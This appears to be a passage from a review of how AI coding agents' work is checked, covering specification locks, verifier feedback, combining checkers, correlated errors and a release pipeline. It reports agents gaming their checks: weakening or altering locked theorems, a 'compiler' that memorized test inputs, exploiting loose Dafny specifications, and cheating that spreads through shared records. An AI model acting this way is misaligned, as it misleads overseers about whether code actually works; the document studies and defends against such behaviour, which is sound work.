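| NuSMV on written plans | a language model's translation | true-or-false variables and a stage counter | before the plan runs | the formal model reaches the goal | translation errors |
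| Lean proofs of planning programs | researchers' conditions for each domain | the set of true facts | once per domain | the program solves every valid problem | expert work on each domain |
| Soteria | a model's translation of policy documents, with human corrections | facts known at each stage, then the trace of calls | before the run and before each call | the plan or call breaks no listed rule | a new plan after every reply |
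| Dafny pipelines | usually the model that writes the code | formulas about the program's variables | after each draft | the code meets its postconditions, if it has any | repair attempts and review of specifications |
| Specula | invariants that agents derive from code and bug reports | variables of a TLA+ model | on existing code | the search found no violation | hours of computing per system |
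| Proofs from fuzz tests | existing fuzz tests and one shared rule against crashes | processor registers and memory | on each compiled program | no input under 64 MB causes a crash | very long proofs that a new release may break |
| SWE-bench | the developers' tests | the running program | on the finished patch | the patch passes those tests | writing tests that catch wrong patches |
| OpenHands stack | project guidelines and the models' own judgment | the agent's trace, the changed lines and the running program | during the work and on the pull request | the models found no serious problem | missed bugs and false alarms |

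None of these is enough alone. Dantas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents' plans. No approach in the 38 studies they reviewed was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning and letting agents finish their tasks. Teams therefore combine checkers. To work well inside a software engineering agent, a checker needs:

1. a specification that the agent can't quietly change
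2. the current state of the system
3. a verdict of "undecided"
4. feedback precise enough to guide a repair
5. enough speed for the loop in which the agent edits and checks
6. a way to stay valid when the code changes.

### Locking the specification

An agent that can't satisfy a specification may change it instead, as Rinard's agent did when it weakened its theorems. Comparing the text of a theorem before and after isn't enough to catch this, because its meaning also depends on definitions elsewhere. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, give an example in Lean. A function called clamp moves a number x into the range from lo to hi:

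clamp(lo, hi, x) = max(lo, min(hi, x))

Suppose clamp(lo, hi, x) returns max(lo, min(hi, x)), and a patch changes it to return min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two versions agree whenever lo is no greater than hi, but can differ otherwise. For example, clamp(5, 0, 7) used to return 5 and now returns 0. The wording of every theorem about clamp stays the same, and every proof still passes.

ProofPatch catches the change because it fingerprints each statement in the full form that Lean's kernel checks, along with every definition the statement relies on. A reviewer can lock a statement or a definition, and ProofPatch then blocks any patch that alters it. To test the locks, Che and colleagues altered theorems, making most of them false, then locked them and asked the language model Qwen3.5-122B for proofs. In most of the 200 runs, the model declined or wrote a file that didn't compile. In 13 runs, it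 changed the locked statement or left the proof unfinished, and ProofPatch rejected all 13 files.

Tests need similar protection. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, rebuilds each program from the agent's source code instead of using a compiled file. It runs each program under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score.

### Current state and undecided cases

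A verdict applies only to the state that the checker examined, so the checker should record that state with the verdict. ProofPatch stores the versions of Lean and every package with each human review. If any version changes, the reviews go back to the reviewer.

A checker also needs a way to report that it reached no verdict, for example because it ran out of time. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) therefore counts timeouts separately, and it labels a failed proof only "potentially incorrect". ProofPatch likewise distinguishes a counterexample that the kernel has confirmed from one that only random testing has found, and it grades inconclusive results separately.

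Rejecting every doubtful patch can reduce the number of issues an agent resolves. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed one agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. Accepting only patches that a language model scored at 0.5 or higher lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. A third verdict, for doubtful patches, could have sent them to a slower test or a person.

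People can't answer every open question, though. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a workflow at Salesforce in which agents initially sent nearly all of their questions to an engineer. The team then separated lookups, such as whether a component already exists, from judgments, such as what the product should do when a requirement is incomplete. Agents can answer lookups by citing the code, while a person makes the judgments. On one feature, the only question that reached a person was whether the fixed part of a text should stay when a user disconnects the text from its data source.

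### Feedback and speed

An agent can repair its work faster if it knows what failed. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the verifier reports each failed proof obligation with its kind and location. A counterexample is even more concrete. If a reviewer removes the condition lo ≤ hi from the theorem that clamp never exceeds hi, ProofPatch finds that clamp returns 1 when lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, which exceeds hi.

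Che and colleagues also tested feedback on unfinished proofs. With up to three rounds of feedback, Qwen completed 37 of 41 small tasks, up from 34, and 7 of 31 tasks from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, up from 4. These gains are small, and some may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. Feedback from the verifier VeriFast can be less useful. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that its error messages about the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs, often fail to identify the root cause.

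The more often a checker runs, the faster it must be. ProofPatch compares two versions of a file in about 10 milliseconds once it has indexed both. Loading a file that uses Mathlib takes 13.5 seconds, but ProofPatch keeps Lean running, so this happens only once per file in each session. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) similarly describes an agent that rebuilt only the affected proof files after most edits and the whole project at major milestones. A search that takes hours, like Specula's, is better suited to a nightly run.

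### Keeping proofs and specifications valid as code changes

Even a harmless change to a program can break its proof. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, took short Lean programs with valid proofs, rewrote the programs without changing what they compute, and ran the old proofs again. When the rewrite moved code into a helper function, only 4% of the human-written proofs still worked on average, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs from three specialized models.

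Most of these failures were easy to fix. Changing a single identifier repaired 51 of the 54 eligible human-written proofs and 58 of the 85 model-written ones. However, the programs were tiny, and half of those with human-written proofs had a one-line body.

When a program's behaviour changes, its specification may have to change too. Wang's example is a garbage collector, which reclaims memory no longer in use. Its original proof assumed that an old object never points to a younger one, which was true because objects could not change after they were created. A new version let programs modify objects, so the assumption became false. Keeping it would have made the proof easier, and Rocq would have accepted the result, but the theorem would not have covered the programs that the new version was meant to support.

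OpenAI's Codex proposed a replacement invariant, which allows such pointers if the collector has recorded them. Wang reviewed it and agreed. After Rocq had accepted the main theorem, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption.

After each edit, a tool has to work out which reviews the edit affects, so that people don't have to review every theorem again. Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, treating every theorem as if someone had reviewed it. ProofPatch flagged 118 of the 12,898 reviews to be repeated. Comparing only the text of each theorem would have missed 78 of those 118, while reviewing every theorem in a changed file would have meant repeating all 12,898.

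Agents can do part of the maintenance themselves. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs bugs in Rinard's compiler and then updates the affected proofs. In *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep a specification in ordinary language and update it with each change to the code. This keeps the two consistent, but a specification updated to match every change can't catch a mistaken one, so only a person should change important rules.

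The developer Markus Eisele suggests keeping such rules in the build, the automatic process that compiles and tests each change. His example in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (2026) is a rule that a shop's stock never becomes negative. The build will apply this rule to the next agent's edits even if that agent never sees the conversation that produced the rule.

### The arithmetic of combining checks

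Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 800 are right. A checker accepts 95% of the right patches and 20% of the wrong ones. A second checker has the same error rates, and when both are used, a patch must pass both.

| Checks | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| One checker | 760 | 40 | 95% |
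| Two, with independent errors | 722 | 8 | 98.9% |
| Two, where half the wrong patches that fool one also fool the other | 722 | 20 | 97.3% |
| Two, with identical errors | 760 | 40 | 95% |

"Independent" means that a wrong patch that fools the first checker is no more likely than any other wrong patch to fool the second. For one checker, the last column is:

P(right | accepted) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

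Here p is the share of patches that are correct, t is the share of correct patches that the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong patches that it accepts. If patches must also pass a second, independent checker, t becomes t² and f becomes f². Because f is much smaller than t, squaring shrinks f by a much larger factor. But the two checkers together reject 78 correct patches instead of 40.

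The result also depends heavily on how often the agent's patches are right. If only 20% were right, as might happen on very hard tasks, the same single checker would give 54% instead of 95%.

### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A test suite is far from independent if its author has already seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs from five language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description, before any code existed, caught 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught only 14%, because they often used the code's wrong output as the expected result.

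Writing the tests first is an easy improvement, but 25% is still low, partly because the researchers left out the most obvious faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found a similar limit of about 30%, even when the models had both a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two versions failed. Independent errors would have produced about 115 such cases.

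Many of the faulty versions contained the same geometry error. They were supposed to calculate the smallest circle that covers three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Letting three versions vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Most of this reduction came from outvoting a few unusually bad programs, one of which failed 10,469 times. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three versions share, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

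*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and when they are more accurate. The first finding favours a reviewer from another developer, but the direct evidence is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the models' original output.

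Asking more reviewers to vote can fail for the same reason. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Nine votes were no better than one on those problems, although they helped on science questions.

The safest second check uses information that the first one lacked. Running a program can reveal something no reader noticed, and a user can say what the request meant. Eisele warns that if one agent writes the code, the formal model and the theorem, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three.

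### Choosing among many attempts

An agent can also try a task several times and submit an attempt that passes the check. Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of submitting a right answer after up to N attempts at the same task:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong. With the figures above, a = 0.76 and s = 0.80. More attempts make it more likely that one is accepted, but S cannot exceed a/s, or 95%.

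That limit assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent instead always solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and never solves the other 200, each new wrong attempt at those 200 has another 20% chance of passing the checker.

| Attempts per task | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| 3 | 800 | 98 | 89% |
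| 10 | 800 | 179 | 82% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized.

Picking the attempt with the highest score can also fail because the checker may have overrated that attempt, and a large overrating becomes more likely with more attempts. Iyengar found that 86% to 93% of the answers chosen this way were right on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when judges voted. On the science questions, only about 43% were right, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

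A team should therefore measure how often the chosen attempts are right, not how often the checker is right about a typical attempt. It also helps to run a final check that wasn't used to choose the attempt. The team should measure again after changing the agent's model, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Standard tests for short Python tasks passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

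### Agents that optimize for the check

An agent that revises its work until it passes a check is, in effect, searching for gaps in that check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests combined the features. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

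The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. Some of it may be unfinished work, since features can fail together without any attempt to cheat. But one "compiler" was clearly a cheat, because it was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap. The gap was largest on the largest programs, where a person is least able to read all the code.

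Proofs have the same weakness if the specification is loose. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards whenever Dafny accepted its programs. The specifications allowed it to return the result of an existing helper function instead of writing the required algorithm, and it learned to do that. The training method in *SpecRL* (2026) gives no credit for specifications that are always true. Without that rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a useful one that fails.

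Closing known loopholes is necessary, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that improving agents may find shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

One agent's shortcut can also spread to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop the spread, since 59 of 172 agents still cheated when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left them in the record.

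Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped, especially before the record contained any accepted cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. They still suggest keeping rejected shortcuts out of the records that other agents read and letting an agent report a bad test without counting that as a failure.

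### A pipeline for the release

The repaired release plan still ran its tests before the migration. A safer plan restores the backup to a separate database, migrates that copy and runs the tests there. It migrates the live database only after those tests pass. The pipeline below is an untested illustration.

| Step | Check | What the check needs to know | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
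| Plan the release | VAL simulates every action | the locked table of actions, and facts read from the live system | whether the table and the release rules are right |
| Build | a separate account rebuilds the program from source | the source files and exact package versions | – |
| Edit configuration | a program checks the format and allowed values, then a different model reviews the change | the original request and the list of permitted settings | what the request means, if it has two reasonable readings |
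| Back up | a script restores the backup to a copy | the backup file and the expected number of records | – |
| Migrate the copy | a script looks for missing or altered records | the data before and after, and the intended changes | whether any unexpected loss is acceptable |
| Run tests | visible tests run first, then hidden ones | the new version, its configuration and the migrated copy | what to do about a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails |
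| Migrate the live database | a script compares the current files and migration with the tested ones | fingerprints from the test run | whether to go ahead |
| Deploy | the server makes the same comparison again | the fingerprints and the live schema | – |

The agent can edit the configuration and propose a plan, but it can't change the table of actions, the hidden tests or the stored fingerprints. To change a rule, it has to ask. When someone changes the table, VAL checks the plan again.

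The quick checks run after every edit. If a visible test fails, the agent gets the input, the expected result and the actual result. If a hidden test fails, the agent gets only the requirement the code missed, since full details would let it fit the code to those tests too. If the agent makes several attempts, the visible tests and the reviewing model are used to choose one, and only that one is run against the hidden tests. After a few hidden-test failures, a person should look at the work instead of letting the agent keep trying.

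The reviewing model can block a change that passed the tests, but it can't approve one that failed. Pandey describes the same rule at Salesforce, where the final judge may only make a verdict stricter. This keeps a persuasive explanation from outweighing a failed test, but a faulty test can also block good work until a person corrects the test.

If a colleague edits the configuration after the tests, the fingerprint check stops the release before it touches the live database, and the agent has to test again. The script locks the configuration before comparing the fingerprints and keeps it locked until the new version is live, so that nobody can edit it between the migration and the deployment. No language model runs while the configuration is locked, so the lock needs to last only as long as the migration and deployment.

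The live migration could still fail, perhaps because a customer has added a record that wasn't in the backup. Restoring the backup would repair the database but erase every order placed since the backup was made. The script should therefore stop, keep the current data and call an engineer to decide whether to restore the backup or repair the new schema.
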